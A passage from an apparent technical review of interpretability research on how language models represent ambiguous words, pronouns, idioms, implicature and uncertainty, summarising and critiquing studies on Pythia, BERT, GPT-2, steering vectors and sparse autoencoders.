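This distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. In the toy model it is 0.78. If the head gives the cue a weight of 0.2, the distance falls to 0.08. If the weight is 0, the vectors are identical, so later layers cannot compute anything from one that they could not compute from the other.

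A model may be able to distinguish two meanings of a word even when their vectors are close together. For example, the cosine distance between (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) is only 0.0001 because the large coordinate they share dominates the calculation, but a later layer could easily distinguish them using the other two coordinates. Whether distances increase with differences in meaning is therefore more informative than how large they are.

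### Homonyms, polysemes and human ratings

A homonym has unrelated meanings, like "bat" (the animal and the club), while a polyseme has related ones, like "lamb" (the animal and its meat). The boundary is blurred because related meanings can become unrelated over time. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) followed two dictionaries, treating a word as a homonym if its meanings had separate entries and as a polyseme if they shared one, but the dictionaries differed on "drill".

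Their dataset, RAW-C, contains 38 homonyms and 74 polysemes. Each word appears in four short sentences, two for each meaning, that usually differ in only one word:

- "He saw a fruit bat." / "He saw a furry bat."
- "He saw a wooden bat." / "He saw a baseball bat."

Four sentences make six pairs, two with the same meaning and four with different meanings. Trott and Bergen asked 77 people, mostly students, to rate how related the two uses of the word were in each pair they saw. On a scale from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning), the median rating was 4 for pairs with the same meaning, 2 for different meanings of a polyseme and 0 for different meanings of a homonym.

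They compared the ratings with cosine distances from ELMo and from BERT, a transformer that attends to the words on both sides. In both models, the vectors for a word were closer together when its meaning was the same, but the models barely distinguished homonyms from polysemes. Compared with people's ratings, the distances were too large between uses of the same meaning and too small between unrelated meanings.

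*Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) found a clearer difference between the two kinds of word, with unrelated meanings reliably further apart in BERT than related ones. Trott and Bergen suggest that the results may differ because Nair and colleagues used natural text. A natural sentence about a cricket bat differs from one about a flying bat in nearly every word, so some of the extra distance could come from the topic. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (2021) found that the best models usually separated homonyms, but relied so strongly on the surrounding words that they misrepresented different meanings in similar sentences.

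### How well Pythia's distances match the ratings

Rivière and Trott used RAW-C to study Pythia, a family of left-to-right models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They kept only the nouns, whose cues come before them. That left 504 sentence pairs, 318 for polysemes and 186 for homonyms. "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" differ only in the cue, so any difference between the vectors at "lamb" must come from the cue through attention.

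For each layer, they fitted a straight line that predicts the human rating of a pair from its cosine distance:

rating ≈ β₀ + β₁ · d

R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the line accounts for. It is 0 if the distances are useless for predicting the ratings and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The figures below come from each model's best layer at the end of training.

| Model or comparison | R² |
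|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.15 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.524 |
| Pythia 6.9B (the best model) | 0.598 |
| Agreement between people | 0.64 |

Each tenfold increase in model size raised the score by about 0.16, though the gains shrank as models grew. The 410M model reached 92% of the 12B model's score with about 3% of its parameters.

A model can exceed the human figure, which apparently measures how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's. Trott and Bergen reported this as a correlation of 0.79, or 0.62 when squared. On the full dataset, a rule that used only whether the two meanings were the same and whether the word was a homonym or a polyseme had an R² of 0.66. A model could therefore score near 0.6 without capturing the fine gradations of human judgement.

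A high R² doesn't prove that the model has selected a meaning either. If a head only copied part of the vector for "marinated" into the vector for "lamb", the distances between uses of "lamb" would mirror the distances between their cues. Two cues for the same meaning are often more similar than two cues for different meanings, so copying alone could predict some of the ratings. Researchers could measure this effect by repeating the regression with the distances between the cues' starting vectors. Only R² above that baseline would be evidence that the model combines the cue with the noun.

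### Heads that attend to the cue

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, so Rivière and Trott could track R² over time. It rose sharply around 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, when the models had processed 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The 14M model was close to its final score by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, while the larger models kept improving.

They then measured how much attention each head gave to the cue when processing the noun. In the 14M model, head 2 in layer 3, or (3,2), gave the cue the most attention, with an average weight of 0.76 at the end of training. Attention to the cue from (3,2) and (3,1) rose at about the same time as R².

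The timing makes these heads good candidates, but other abilities appeared at about the same steps. In nine further training runs of the 14M model with different random starting values, the model also learned to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden" at around that time. R² rose on a similar schedule in all nine runs, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest. Models with the same architecture and data can therefore use different layers to separate a word's meanings.

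RAW-C always puts the cue directly before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous word, whatever it is, would look like a disambiguation head. Rivière and Trott ran three tests to find out which heads did more than attend to the previous word.

| Test | What happened in the 14M model | What happened in the 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the head's average attention to previous words in general | (3,1) and (3,2) both gave the cue extra attention during training, but only (3,2) still did at the end | 11 heads gave the cue extra attention |
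| Move the cue, as in "friendly sort of lamb" | (3,1) still attended to "friendly", while (3,2) attended mostly to "of" | Several heads still attended to the cue |
| Use a verb as the cue for a noun ("He swung the bat"), or a noun as the cue for a verb ("The pond was drained") | Other heads took over, mostly in layer 6, with different ones for verbs and nouns | A few heads attended to both kinds of cue |

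Head (3,2) seems to attend to the previous word, with some preference for modifiers. Head (3,1) can find a modifier that is further away, but it doesn't handle other kinds of cue. In "He swung the bat", the cue is a verb, and "the" separates it from the noun. That gap could explain why (3,2) fails on such sentences, but not why (3,1) fails, because (3,1) handled the longer gap in "friendly sort of lamb".

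Rivière and Trott conclude that neither is a general disambiguation head, although both may help disambiguate nouns. The 410M model has better candidates. Rivière and Trott ranked its heads by combining the test results with how closely each head's attention followed R² during training, and chose the top six for ablation.

### What happened when they ablated the heads

An attention head's query and key matrices determine how much weight it gives each token. Rivière and Trott set both matrices of a head to zero, or reset them to their values after the first training step. As a control, they did the same to lower-scoring candidate heads in the same layers.

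| Model and layers | Extra loss in R², matrices set to zero | Extra loss in R², matrices from step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14M, best layer | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 410M, average over layers | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 410M, best layer | none detected | none detected |

"Extra" means beyond the loss in R² from ablating the control heads, over the course of training. In the 14M model, the extra loss of 0.03 is a fifth of the final R² of 0.15, so the two heads matter. Ablating (3,1) did more damage early in training and ablating (3,2) did more damage later, which Rivière and Trott describe as the second head taking over from the first. In the 410M model, the damage was greatest in the first 12 of its 24 layers. By the last layers, it was no different from the damage from ablating the controls, except at step 1,000.

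Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads are redundant. The model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the 14M model, and several may supply the same information. The recovery in later layers fits this explanation because it suggests that the information arrived by another route.

The small effect could have other explanations. Rivière and Trott chose the six heads partly because those heads attended to cues in the modified sentences, and they acknowledge that other heads may matter more for the original sentences. Researchers could test for redundancy by ablating larger and larger groups of heads. If the heads are redundant, removing a whole group should do much more damage than the total from removing each head separately.

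The ablation also disables a head only partly. With its query and key matrices set to zero, the head's attention weights no longer depend on the words, but the head still passes on information from them. If it spreads its attention evenly over the five words of "She liked the marinated lamb", the cue "marinated" gets a weight of 0.2. In the toy model, reducing the cue's weight from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the distance between the two meanings from 0.78 to 0.08.

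R² might not change even after such a large cut in distances. If an ablation halved every distance, the fitted line would become twice as steep and R² would stay the same. An unchanged R² in the 410M model therefore shows that the pattern of distances survived, but the meanings could still have moved closer together. Reporting the average distance between different meanings before and after ablation would show whether they did.

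These results identify some of the attention heads that bring context to an ambiguous noun, at least in the 14M model. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads are specific to ambiguous words, and suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork" to find out. Even if they are, their attention to a cue would be strongest in sentences whose meaning is settled, where a signal of unresolved ambiguity should be weakest.

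### Sparse autoencoder features for separate senses

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had one feature for each meaning of a word, researchers could see directly whether one or several were active. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested for such features in GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each pair, they checked whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both sentences. Ideally, it would be the same when the word's meaning was the same and different otherwise.

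The most active features sometimes correspond well to meanings. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the feature's direction pointed towards output words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it pointed towards "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The match is less convincing for "ball" meaning a dance. The top words included fragments such as "oons", which completes "balloons", and Minegishi and colleagues cite only "park" as relevant. They acknowledge that the most active feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

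To find where in the model the meanings separate, Minegishi and colleagues also measured specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs whose most active features differ. Specificity rose from about layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers onwards. In layer 4, it was higher for the output of attention than for the MLP or the residual stream. They infer that deeper layers and attention help distinguish meanings.

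Specificity is a poor basis for this conclusion, because noise also increases it. An SAE that activated features at random would almost always have different top features in two sentences, so its specificity would be nearly perfect, but it would fail on nearly every pair with the same meaning. Minegishi and colleagues found that a random SAE gets the highest possible specificity, and they advise against relying on this measure alone. The SAEs for deeper layers also reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the SAE for attention output had a lower F1 score, which reflects how well it handles same-meaning pairs. Both results are consistent with some of the extra specificity being noise.

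A fairer comparison would use accuracy. Because the two kinds of pair are equally common,

accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

where recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature. Noise that raises specificity by 20 points while lowering recall by 20 points leaves accuracy unchanged.

Other evidence about depth is mixed. Liu's *Modeling Ambiguity*, a summary of doctoral research, reports that the early-to-middle layers of left-to-right models were best for judging whether two uses of a word had the same meaning, while BERT improved towards its last layers. But in Pythia 410M, also a left-to-right model, the last layer was best by Rivière and Trott's measure.

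Separate features for "space" as the universe and "space" as a gap would help researchers study ambiguity, but neither would represent ambiguity itself. Minegishi and colleagues recorded only the most active feature, so their method can't show whether a feature for the other meaning was also active. Researchers could use their pairs to find a feature for each meaning, then give the model an ambiguous sentence such as "She liked the space" to test whether both features activate.

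### The spread of a word's vectors

Another approach is to compare the vectors a word has across many sentences. In *Shades of meaning*, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 2.6 million passages of about 100 words from the British National Corpus, covering 641 target words. They ran the passages through BERT and computed the average cosine distance between each word's vectors. The vectors of words with several meanings or senses were more spread out than those of unambiguous words. Vectors for polysemes appeared even more spread out than those for homonyms, although Cevoli and colleagues caution against giving this difference much weight.

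To find out whether the spread reflected meaning, they studied 500 passages each for "bark", a homonym, and "shade", a polyseme. They labeled the meanings by machine-translating the passages into Italian, which has different words for a dog's bark and a tree's bark. Human judges largely agreed with these labels.

| | "bark" | "shade" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | 2 | 14 |
| Average cosine similarity, same meaning | 0.57 | 0.55 |
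| Average cosine similarity, different meanings | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Classifier accuracy, translation labels | 94% | 74% |
| Classifier accuracy, human labels | 98% | 84% |

In BERT, which was trained only on text, the vectors for "bark" form two clusters with little between them, while those for "shade" form several overlapping clusters. Psychologists have proposed a similar arrangement for human memory, in which the unrelated meanings of a homonym lie far apart and the related senses of a polyseme lie close together.

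The spread describes a word's vectors across thousands of passages, but a model processing one sentence has only one vector for "bark". Given their length, most of the passages probably contained plenty of cues to the word's meaning, so the clusters show where BERT puts the word once its meaning is clear. Cevoli and colleagues did not separately examine passages that leave the meaning ambiguous.

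A word's starting vector could indicate that the word has several meanings. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* mentions an attempt to train a classifier to predict whether a word is ambiguous. However, a classifier that used only starting vectors would give the same answer for "bank" in every sentence, whether or not the sentence contained a cue to its meaning.

### When no cue settles the meaning

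Liu describes experiments that gave a system trained to choose between dictionary senses either the target word alone or the word with progressively more context. The system's uncertainty about the right sense fell with each addition of context, as it should. But this uncertainty was measured from the system's output, so the result doesn't show where the hidden vectors encode it, or whether an ordinary language model computes it.

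*Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) compared BERT's last-layer vector for "bank" in "She sees the bank" with its vectors for four other words in the same sentence frame, two for each meaning, such as "shore" in "She sees the shore". It repeated the comparison after adding a cue for one meaning or the other, and did the same for "lead". The table averages the published cosine similarities over the two comparison words for each meaning.

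| Sentence | Similarity to the first meaning | Similarity to the second meaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| | *treasury, ATM* | *shore, beach* | |
| She sees the bank. | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.07 |
| She deposits it at the bank. | 0.605 | 0.52 | 0.085 |
| She swims toward the bank. | 0.495 | 0.685 | −0.19 |
| | *advantage, win* | *iron, metal* | |
| She has the lead. | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| She scored and took the lead. | 0.625 | 0.465 | 0.16 |
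| She lifted the lead. | 0.535 | 0.585 | −0.05 |

Without a cue, BERT's vector for "bank" leans towards the financial meaning almost as much as it does after "deposits", so on this measure it seems to represent the more common meaning. For "lead" without a cue, the difference is 0.03, about two fifths of the way from the value in the metal sentence to the value in the advantage sentence, so the vector looks more like a blend. GPT-2 gave similar results for "bank", but its vector for "lead" was closer to the words for an advantage in all three sentences, even after "lifted".

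In the first row, the vector for "bank" is closer to the financial words than it is after "deposits", and also fairly close to the water-related ones. This may not mean that both meanings are active, because the comparison words appeared in the frame "She sees the…", which matches only the sentence without a cue. Sharing a frame probably raises the similarity to every comparison word, whatever "bank" means. The differences in the last column largely avoid this problem because a general increase cancels out.

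A vector near the middle doesn't show much by itself either. In the toy model, "lamb" starts at (1, 1), halfway between the vectors for the animal and the meat, at a cosine distance of 0.22 from each. It stays there if no cue moves it. A blend of meanings can therefore be just the unchanged starting vector, without any computation that compares the readings.

The lexical direction that Nikas and colleagues computed is the average difference between ambiguous sentences and an even blend of their readings, but they recorded it while the model was answering a question about ambiguity. To allow for uneven blends, researchers could split the vector without a cue, h₀, into a mixture of the vectors for the two clear meanings, h_A and h_B, and a remainder r:

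h₀ = a h_A + (1 − a) h_B + r

Suppose a word has two meanings, each with its own vector. The word's vector in a sentence can be written as a weighted average of those two vectors, with weights a and 1 − a, plus a remainder r, where a is chosen to make r as short as possible. When r is small, a value of a near 0 or 1 means the model has settled on one meaning, and a value near one half means the vector is a blend of both. A large r could contain a signal of ambiguity.

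RAW-C would be a good starting point for measuring r without asking the model about ambiguity, because it already has sentences that make each meaning of a word clear. The sentences added to it would need modifiers that leave the meaning open, as in "He saw a large bat", because r could otherwise reflect the absence of a modifier. The same measurement would be needed for unambiguous nouns, because "large" differs from "furry" and "wooden" in ways unrelated to ambiguity. If r pointed in the same direction for "bat", "bank" and other ambiguous nouns, but "He saw a large frog" had no similar component, that direction would be a good candidate for a signal that a word's meaning is open.

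## Unclear reference and implied meaning

In "Anna told Maria that she had won", every word has a clear meaning and the grammar allows only one structure, but "she" could be either woman. In "He would kick the bucket", it is unclear whether the speaker means the words literally. Most experiments on how models process pronouns internally use sentences with one clearly correct antecedent (the earlier phrase that the pronoun stands for), so they show how models resolve reference but not what happens when it remains ambiguous. The evidence that a model represents both readings at once is stronger for idioms.

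### Two candidates for one pronoun

Replacing either name in "Anna told Maria that she had won" with "Tom" makes it clear who won without changing the number of words. If a model has resolved "she" to Anna, its activations from "she" onwards should resemble those for "Anna told Tom that she had won". If it represents both readings, features that mark Anna as the winner in that sentence and features that mark Maria as the winner in "Tom told Maria that she had won" should be active at the same token. A signal for the ambiguity itself should be active in the original sentence and inactive in both clear ones.

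But only the original mentions two women, so a feature that counts women's names would also fit this description. The sentence "Anna told Maria that it had rained" would reveal such a feature, because the feature would activate even though nothing is unclear.

*AmbiCoref* (2023) avoids the problem by choosing verbs that make the reference clear or unclear. According to *Correct-Detect* (2025), it contains 968 ambiguous and 962 clear sentences, each with two people in the first clause and a pronoun for one of them in the second. To give an invented example, "she" points to Anna in "Anna apologised to Maria because she had been rude", but could mean either woman in "Anna wrote to Maria because she had been rude". People were less sure of the referent in the ambiguous sentences, but the output of most coreference systems hardly differed between the two sets.

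*It Depends* (2025) pairs clear and ambiguous versions of a short text that mentions several objects, followed by a user question such as "Why can it fly?" The clear version mentions one object that can fly and one that can't, while the ambiguous version mentions two that can fly and one that can't. A probe trained to detect ambiguity in these texts could succeed by counting objects, so the clear version would need a second object that can't fly before the texts were used for probing.

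### How models link pronouns to antecedents

A pronoun's vector can contain its antecedent. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) built two artificial vectors for each pronoun, one that combined fixed word vectors for the pronoun and its antecedent, and one that used another noun from the sentence instead. The pattern of similarities among BERT's own pronoun vectors was closer to the pattern for the antecedents. In *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns Shared Task* (2019), a fine-tuned BERT used only the pronoun's final vector e to decide whether it stood for person A, person B or neither:

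P = softmax(Wᵀe)

Every pronoun in the training data had one correct label. Training also changed all of BERT's weights, so the classifier's success doesn't show that BERT stored the antecedent before this training.

*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) turns a pronoun's hidden state into a picture, using models that produce both text and images. The picture should show a candle when the text ends with "He lit it", and something else when it ends with "He ate it". Without extra training, Show-o2 produced the right picture for both endings in 16 of 20 pairs, while three other models did so in 0, 4 and 0. The verb before "it" settles the reference, so these pronouns are not ambiguous. An ending such as "He bought it" would leave the reference ambiguous. A picture of both objects would then suggest that the hidden state represented both, but a picture of only one would be hard to interpret,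 because the image generator might have left out the other.

In the causal study *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) come closer to testing how candidate referents compete. They gave models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B, sentence beginnings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the next word could be "them" or "her". In a second version, a bike replaced the sister, which makes "them" unlikely because people don't wave at bikes. They wrote 300 beginnings of each type, all equally long. They then patched activations from the bike version into the sister version, one component at a time, and measured how far the probability of "them" fell.

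Only one attention layer, layer 23, affected the output directly, and two of its heads had the strongest effect. At the last word, "at", one of these heads attended mostly to both Mary and the second item when that item was her sister, but mostly to Mary alone when it was a bike. Dang and colleagues also replaced the head's query, key and value separately. Replacing the query, which is computed at the last word, made no difference, while replacing the key or the value, which are computed at the second item, sharply reduced the probability of "them". The information that the two can form a group therefore seems to be present already at "sister".

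Here "them" has only one reading, in which it refers to both women, so attention to both is not evidence of two readings. The same attention pattern would mean something different if the next word were "her", which could refer to Mary or her sister. Dang and colleagues point out this ambiguity in "her", but they studied the choice of pronoun rather than its interpretation.

Their data may already allow a test of how the model interprets ambiguous pronouns. One head in layer 13 attends from each pronoun to its antecedent, such as from "her" to Mary and from "he" to John. Because they randomised the characters' genders, some sentences should begin like "When Anna saw Mary and her sister", where the sister could be Anna's or Mary's. Comparing the head's attention from "her" in these sentences with its attention when the subject is a man would show whether it divides its attention between the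 two candidates. As with the garden-path features, the comparison should be made sentence by sentence, because averages wouldn't be enough. The same team's earlier behavioural study, *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025), found that models' answers about ambiguous pronouns depended heavily on how the models were prompted.

### Which object in the picture the question means

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and a question like "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the image shows several men. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tried to make these models respond better to such questions by steering them. They tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on two datasets. When a question is ambiguous, the model should ask which person or object the user means in the ClearVQA dataset, and give an answer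 for each candidate in AQuA.

In both datasets, every ambiguous item has a question that could refer to more than one person or object. In the clear items, the question or the image shows which one is meant. Riedler and colleagues had an annotator check the ClearVQA questions against their images, because many weren't really ambiguous. Of 1,928 questions, the annotator labelled 995 ambiguous and 633 clear, and the team discarded the rest.

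To compute the steering vector, they showed the model an image, a question and two possible responses, labelled A and B. One response asked for clarification or listed the possible interpretations, while the other committed to a single interpretation. They recorded the activation with each letter as the chosen answer. The steering vector, v, is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of response. The ambiguity-aware response was A about half the time, so the effect of the letters should cancel out. They then used v as a probe, with the cut-off halfway between the two means. In layers 20 to 24, where they later steered, v separated the two kinds of response with 99.2–100% accuracy in all three models and both datasets. As a control, they measured how well v separated A from B. Accuracy was high in the early layers but at most 50.2% in the steered ones.

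The control shows that v doesn't track the letter in those layers, although the balanced design makes a score near 50% almost automatic. A probe that identifies every ambiguity-aware response can be right about the letter only half the time if half of those responses are labelled A. The control can't rule out that v tracks differences in form. On ClearVQA, one response is a question and the other is a statement. On AQuA, one describes several objects and the other only one. A direction that encoded only whether the chosen option was a question would separate the ClearVQA responses perfectly. Replacing the single-interpretation response with an irrelevant question, such as "Would you like more detail?", would test for this.

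### A direction for responses and a direction for inputs

Even a perfect score would not show that v distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones, because both activations in each pair come from the same image and question. Suppose coordinate x₁ is 1 when the question is ambiguous and 0 when it is clear, while x₂ is 1 when the chosen response asks for clarification and 0 when it doesn't. For an ambiguous question, the two activations are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), because the ambiguity signal x₁ is the same in both and cancels, however strong it is.

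Finding a direction that represents ambiguity in the input requires comparing ambiguous questions with clear ones. If the model asks for clarification on the ambiguous questions and answers the clear ones, the resulting direction mixes the ambiguity of the question with the type of response. The abstention vector of Zhang and colleagues may have this problem. The comparison isolates ambiguity only if the model responds in the same way to both sets of questions.

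The steering results are consistent with v being a direction for responses. Riedler and colleagues found that steering with v had limited effects on its own. Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3% of ambiguous ClearVQA questions with steering alone, 44% with only a prompt telling it to ask about ambiguous questions, and 92% with both. But steering also made models ask or list when they should have answered directly. The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets, and counts a response as appropriate if it asks or lists after an ambiguous question and answers directly after a clear one.

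| Method | Asks or lists, ambiguous questions | Asks or lists, clear questions | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| Prompt and steering, with a classifier choosing the sign | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

The prompt alone produced appropriate responses in 61.6% of cases on average, so adding v to every input made the models ask or list more often without making them better at deciding when to do so.

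The improvement in the last row came from a separate input classifier. Riedler and colleagues trained it on Qwen3-VL's residual stream at the final token of the prompt and used its prediction to decide whether to add or subtract v. It correctly classified 77.2% of the ClearVQA questions and 93.8% of the AQuA questions.

This classifier is better evidence than v that a model encodes unresolved reference, and its lower score, on ClearVQA, is more informative than its score on AQuA. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 83.7% on AQuA, so the labels there depend heavily on wording. The same method reached only 59.2% on ClearVQA, where classifiers based on other image-and-text models reached at most 66.3%. Qwen3-VL's activations therefore contain information, beyond what the question's words provide, about whether the image settles the reference. But Riedler and colleagues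 didn't steer along the classifier's direction, so their results don't show whether the model uses this information when it responds.

When a model is prompted to list candidates, some of them may not exist. The same problem arose when an ambiguity vector produced a fictitious Dalai Lama. An annotator checked 50 responses per model to ambiguous AQuA questions. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 of the 50 listed several candidates and described the image accurately, and another 9 to 16 listed several but contained factual errors.

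### "Some" that may mean "not all"

"Some boys play" usually implies that not all of them do, although the sentence is still literally true if they all play. Linguists call this implication a scalar implicature because it comes from comparing "some" with the stronger word "all".

No published experiment seems to have found both readings of "some" in a model's activations. The nearest evidence comes from the text that reasoning models write before they answer. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. They varied how much the models could write before answering, and also cut the reasoning off at successive points to force an answer. In Qwen3-8B, 128 tokens of reasoning raised the share of "not all" answers by 37.2 percentage points compared with no reasoning, but reasoning of unrestricted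 length lowered it by 28.2. Extra reasoning moved 30 of 40 open models towards the literal reading of "some", "or" or both.

Kou and colleagues caution that cutting the text intervenes in the reasoning rather than reading out a hidden interpretation. Each forced answer also gives only one reading, so the results show that the preferred reading changes over time but not whether the other reading is still active.

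A study of internal representations would have to control for models' prior expectations. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answered every question about "some" and "all" correctly without seeing what the speaker had said. A probe could therefore detect "not all" in the activations even if the model hadn't inferred it from the sentence. Researchers could also mistake knowledge of word meanings for an inference. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) found that models encode a lot of information about the strength of adjectives such as "warm" and "scalding", but poorly capture how readily people draw an implicature from each one.

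Varying the context avoids both problems, because it can change the reading while the sentence stays the same. "Some boys play" implies "not all" more strongly if the speaker has watched every boy than if she has seen only a few. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that vary the speaker's knowledge, and researchers could use these to compare a model's activations at the last word of the same sentence in each scenario.

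### Irony and indirect requests

There also seems to be no published evidence of how models represent irony internally, although suitable test sentences exist. *(RSA)²* (2025) gives an example in which Lara tries on a dress and asks whether it fits, and Simon answers that it must be custom made. He means it in the version where the dress fits perfectly, but is being ironic in the version where it is far too long. Because his words are identical in both versions, the wording of his remark cannot be a confound.

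A probe trained on these two versions could still succeed by detecting whether the dress fits. Adding a critical remark, such as "It looks terrible on you", would prevent this. That remark is literal if the dress looks terrible and a tease if it looks perfect, so neither the fit of the dress nor the tone of the remark would predict irony on its own. To study ambiguity, researchers would also need a third context that doesn't mention how the dress fits. If features for the sincere and ironic readings were both active after that context, but only one set was active after each of the other two, the model would be maintaining both readings.

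Nikas and colleagues computed a pragmatic direction that may cover some indirect requests, such as "Can you pick me up later?" But it averages over several kinds of pragmatic ambiguity, so it can't show how a model represents these requests in particular.

### Idioms that could be literal

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest internal evidence for two competing readings. The researchers studied 245 idioms whose literal meanings people had rated as plausible, mainly using Llama 3.2 1B. Each idiom appeared in an unfinished sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuing with "old" or "sick" would suggest that he dies, while "angry" or "mad" would suggest that he kicks a container. For each idiom, the researchers chose 20 possible next tokens for each reading and added up the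 model's probabilities for them, giving a total F for the figurative reading and L for the literal one.

They first replaced the activations at the idiom's tokens with their average over all the idiom sentences, one component at a time. This had an effect mostly in the first four layers. Replacing layer 1's attention output lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16. They conclude that early layers retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one.

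The evidence for retrieval is stronger than the evidence for suppression, because token probabilities add up to 1. Suppose F is 0.5, L is 0.2 and all other tokens share 0.3. If F falls to 0.2 and everything else grows in proportion, L rises to 0.32, even though nothing was suppressing it. Measuring L relative to unrelated tokens would distinguish the two explanations.

Oh and colleagues then investigated how each reading reaches the prediction. They replaced activations in the idiom sentence with those from a figurative paraphrase ("He would die…") or a literal one ("He would kick the container…"). In one set of runs, they changed only the token "because". In the other, they changed the idiom's tokens and restored "because" to its original state, so the change could reach the prediction only by bypassing that token. The table shows the largest average effect at any layer.

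| Where they changed the activations | Source | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| "because" | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| idiom, bypassing "because" | figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| idiom, bypassing "because" | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Changing the idiom directly had the largest effect on L, which suggests that the direct route mainly carries the literal reading, while the route through "because" favours the figurative one. Each route favoured the same reading in the larger Llama model and the two Qwen models also tested.

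On this account, the model represents both readings at once, at different tokens and along different routes. The evidence has two gaps. First, replacing the idiom with "die" adds the figurative meaning as well as removing the literal one, so part of the fall in L may come from the gain in F. Second, the effects are again averages, so they can't establish that both readings are active for the same idiom. Counting the idioms for which removing each reading makes the continuations that fit it less likely would close this gap.

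Context that favours the literal reading doesn't remove the figurative one. For example, kicking a bucket is more likely to be literal after a sentence about a vending machine eating someone's coins. In such contexts, removing the feed-forward output of layer 1 still lowered F by 0.33. Since F is a probability, it must have been at least 0.33 before the removal, so the model was still giving the figurative continuations substantial weight. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the balance towards the literal reading. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) likewise found that Gemma 2 2B assigns figurative meanings in early layers, and identified attention heads that are active for several different idioms.

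Those heads may respond to idioms in general, whether or not they are ambiguous. "By and large" is an idiom with no sensible literal reading, so a head that detects idioms should respond to it as strongly as to "kick the bucket". A head that detects ambiguity should respond only to "kick the bucket", and less strongly when the context makes clear which reading the speaker means.

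## How ambiguity signals relate to signals of uncertainty

A model should ask what the user means when a question has two readings, but asking won't help when the question has only one reading and the model lacks the fact needed to answer it. In both cases, the model may split its probability evenly between two answers. Most of the uncertainty signals that researchers have found in language models reflect how spread out the output probabilities are or how likely an answer is to be wrong, so a unit that responds to ambiguous questions could be one of these signals. There is some evidence that activations contain information about ambiguity beyond these signals, but no published study seems to have varied ambiguity and knowledge separately while recording activations.

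### Where interpretive uncertainty belongs

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. The uncertainty is aleatoric because more training data would not let a model predict heads with more than 50% confidence. Uncertainty about the capital of Mongolia is epistemic because a model can learn the answer.

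The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information one takes as given. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap when measured by one feature but may become separable once a second is added. The same issue arises with ambiguous questions. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguity as aleatoric, since knowing more about television wouldn't help a model determine whether "When did The Office end?" concerns the British or the American series. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) argues that ambiguity fits this category poorly because a clarifying question can remove it. Interpretive uncertainty is therefore reducible only if the conversation can continue after the prompt.

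Treating interpretation as a separate source of uncertainty is clearer. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "factual" and "semantic" uncertainty. Goloburda and colleagues add another source, since a question with one reading may have several correct answers. If someone asks for an example of a desert animal, a model that can name dozens will spread its probability over them, even though the question is clear and the model isn't missing any knowledge needed to answer it.

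### Splitting one bit of uncertainty

Let x be the question, Z the intended reading and Y the answer. The entropy of the answer measures how uncertain it is:

H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

It is 0 bits if one answer is certain and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. We can split it into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; Z | x) + H(Y | x, Z)

The mutual information, I(Y; Z | x), is the average number of bits by which uncertainty about the answer would fall if the user revealed which reading they meant. The remainder, H(Y | x, Z), is the average uncertainty left after that. It includes uncertainty from missing knowledge and from there being several correct answers.

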